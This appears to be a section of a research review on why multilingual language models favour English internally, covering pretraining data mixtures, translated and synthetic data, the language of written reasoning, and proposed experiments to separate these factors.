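*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, by Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, offers this as a reason why English helps models learn other languages. The researchers trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on web text in 30 languages. They varied English's share under two budgets, to separate the effect of adding English from that of losing text in other languages:

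| | Fixed total budget | Fixed non-English budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 100 billion | 112 to 224 billion |
| Non-English tokens | 100 billion down to none | About 90 billion |
| English share | 0% to 100% | 20% to 60% |
| Loss on other languages | Stable up to about 40% English, then worse | Little change |
| Benchmark scores in other languages | No drop reported above 50% English | Little change |

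Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose for the other languages only when they had less training text, so English itself doesn't seem to have harmed them. Both model sizes gave similar results.

These experiments measured performance, not latent language. When English made up 40% of the fixed total budget, it had eight times as many tokens as Russian, the next largest language. The middle layers could have used English much more at a 40% share than at 0% without any visible effect on the other languages' loss.

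Foroutan and colleagues also compared English with Russian as a "pivot", meaning a language with plenty of text that helps the model learn others, not one that appears in the middle layers. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages and others written in Cyrillic, adding English, Russian or an even mix of the two. English and Russian helped about equally when the pivot made up no more than half of the corpus. At 60% or more, Russian was slightly better. The mix gave the lowest loss overall.

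The models with English as the pivot were also trained on Russian, so this result may not show that the quality of English text can make up for its distance from the Slavic languages. When English made up 50% of their text, Russian made up 11%, more than any other language except English. These models may have benefited from the Russian text, which would also explain why a Russian pivot had an advantage only when the English models had little Russian left.

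In another experiment, 3-billion-parameter models trained without English documents predicted English better when more of their text came from high-resource languages. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between English and some of these languages, such as German and French. But English performance correlated slightly more strongly with the amount of Slavic text (0.85) than with the amount of Germanic text (0.81). English words in the other languages' documents could be part of the explanation, because removing English documents doesn't remove those words.

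Training on English alone for the first quarter of the run made no difference to the final loss on most other languages. The order of languages may still have affected the middle layers, but the final loss can't show whether it did.

None of these experiments varied the quality of the English text, so they can't show how much it matters. Quality does differ between languages. When Leino and Tiedemann filtered their web text for low-quality content, they removed about 8.8% of the Finnish documents but only 1.4% of the English ones. That left only about 20 billion Finnish tokens, so they had to repeat the Finnish text. Von Rad and colleagues avoided some of this imbalance by using English and non-English collections filtered in the same way. Their data would be a good starting point for a test, although equal filtering doesn't guarantee that the texts cover the same subjects.

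### Synthetic and translated data

Developers who lack text in a language can translate English documents into it or have a model generate new text in it. A Korean translation of an English page counts as Korean, but its subject, examples and order of ideas come from the English original. Such text could bring Korean hidden states closer to English ones while appearing to reduce English's share of the corpus.

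Wang and colleagues tested a related kind of data, English documents in which models had translated some parts into Chinese. Adding 100 million Chinese tokens in this form improved Chinese test scores at least as much as adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text. On a two-dimensional map of middle-layer states, English and Chinese sentences mixed much more when the translations in the training text replaced the English than when they followed it in brackets. This is evidence that synthetic text can change the middle layers, but the map doesn't show which language's states moved.

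To create training data, *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) had a model write its reasoning on Korean problems mostly in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned more from these examples than from reasoning written entirely in English or entirely in Korean. Developers therefore have a practical reason to include English even when building a Korean model. The effect on the language a model uses internally is unknown.

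### English in written reasoning

Reasoning models often write their reasoning in English. This is output, and it can differ from what the middle layers decode to.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, asked six models to reason in 11 languages. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used the requested language only 46% of the time on competition mathematics. The table shows what it wrote when the question was in the requested language too:

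| Language of question and request | Reasoning in that language | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 99.8% | None |
| German | 96.4% | English, 1.7% |
| Chinese | 91.4% | English, 0.5% |
| Japanese | 8.8% | Chinese, 80.2% |
| French | 3.3% | English, 96.7% |

The remaining reasoning had other language labels. The model is unlikely to have seen enough more German than French in pretraining to explain the gap between them. The language of written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to corpus share, and probably to latent language.

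The language a model reasons in is also easy to change. When Qi and colleagues began the reasoning with a sentence in the requested language, the model continued in that language 98% of the time, though its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. Further training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 examples per language also reduced the mismatch between the requested language and the one it reasoned in. Jinnai notes that some developers, including those of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, reward a model during training for keeping to one language.

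Training on specialised data may push a model towards English. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that most models reasoned in the language they were asked to use. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had further pretraining on mathematics, often wrote a few sentences in French, Afrikaans or Swahili and then switched to English. Even with the switch, only 15.6% of its answers were correct in French, far fewer than when it reasoned in English from the start.

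A training experiment in *LinguaMap* gives the clearest evidence that a model's written language can change while its latent language stays the same. The experiment retrained only the last few layers of Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM 7.1B, which contain 3% to 5% of the parameters. Both models then answered in the intended language more than 98% of the time, without losing accuracy. The earlier layers were frozen, so their hidden states for any given text did not change.

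English-heavy training after pretraining could still affect the middle layers when it changes all the parameters. Instruction tuning had only a small effect in the larger models that Bayazit and colleagues tested, but training models to write out long reasoning may have a larger one. Instructions derived from English may also contribute to Aya-23's internal use of English.

### Experiments that would isolate each factor

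A suitable starting point would be a model trained on an equal mix of English and Japanese, with a balanced tokenizer and a little French and Korean for the test prompts. Researchers could then measure *a*, English's general advantage over Japanese in the middle layers, on translations between French and Korean. Changing one factor at a time would show how much each contributes:

| Factor | Change |
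|---|---|
| English in other pages | Replace English words in French, Korean and Japanese pages with native equivalents |
| Code | Translate comments, names and keywords into Japanese |
| Translation pairs | Pair French and Korean texts with Japanese translations instead of English ones |
| Quality and range | Match the subjects and filtering of the two main languages, then lower the quality of each in turn |
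| Synthetic data | Translate from Japanese originals instead of English ones |
| Reasoning training | Train copies of the same base model on the same solutions in English or Japanese |

Suppose *a* is 0.9 with the usual English translations and 0.3 without any translations (invented numbers). The translations would account for the difference of 0.6, which multiplies the ratio of the English word's probability to the Japanese word's by about 1.8. If *a* fell to −0.3 when the translations paired other languages with Japanese instead of English, that would be even stronger evidence of their effect, because translations would have favoured whichever language they linked to the others.

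Translating the English in code is better than deleting the code, because a model trained without code might also lose abilities that have nothing to do with English. Replacing English words in other pages removes English tokens, so the researchers would have to add the same number back as ordinary English text. The factors may also overlap. A model could learn the link between *fleur* and "flower" from either a mixed page or a translation, so removing only one might have little effect, and researchers should also train a model with both removed.

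A smaller test needs no new training, because Shao and colleagues have released their models. Researchers could give the French ones cloze prompts in French and compare the versions trained with and without bilingual documents. Both versions use the same tokenizer and were trained on almost the same amounts of English and French. If the middle layers decoded to much less English in the version without bilingual documents, those documents would be the likely cause of the difference.
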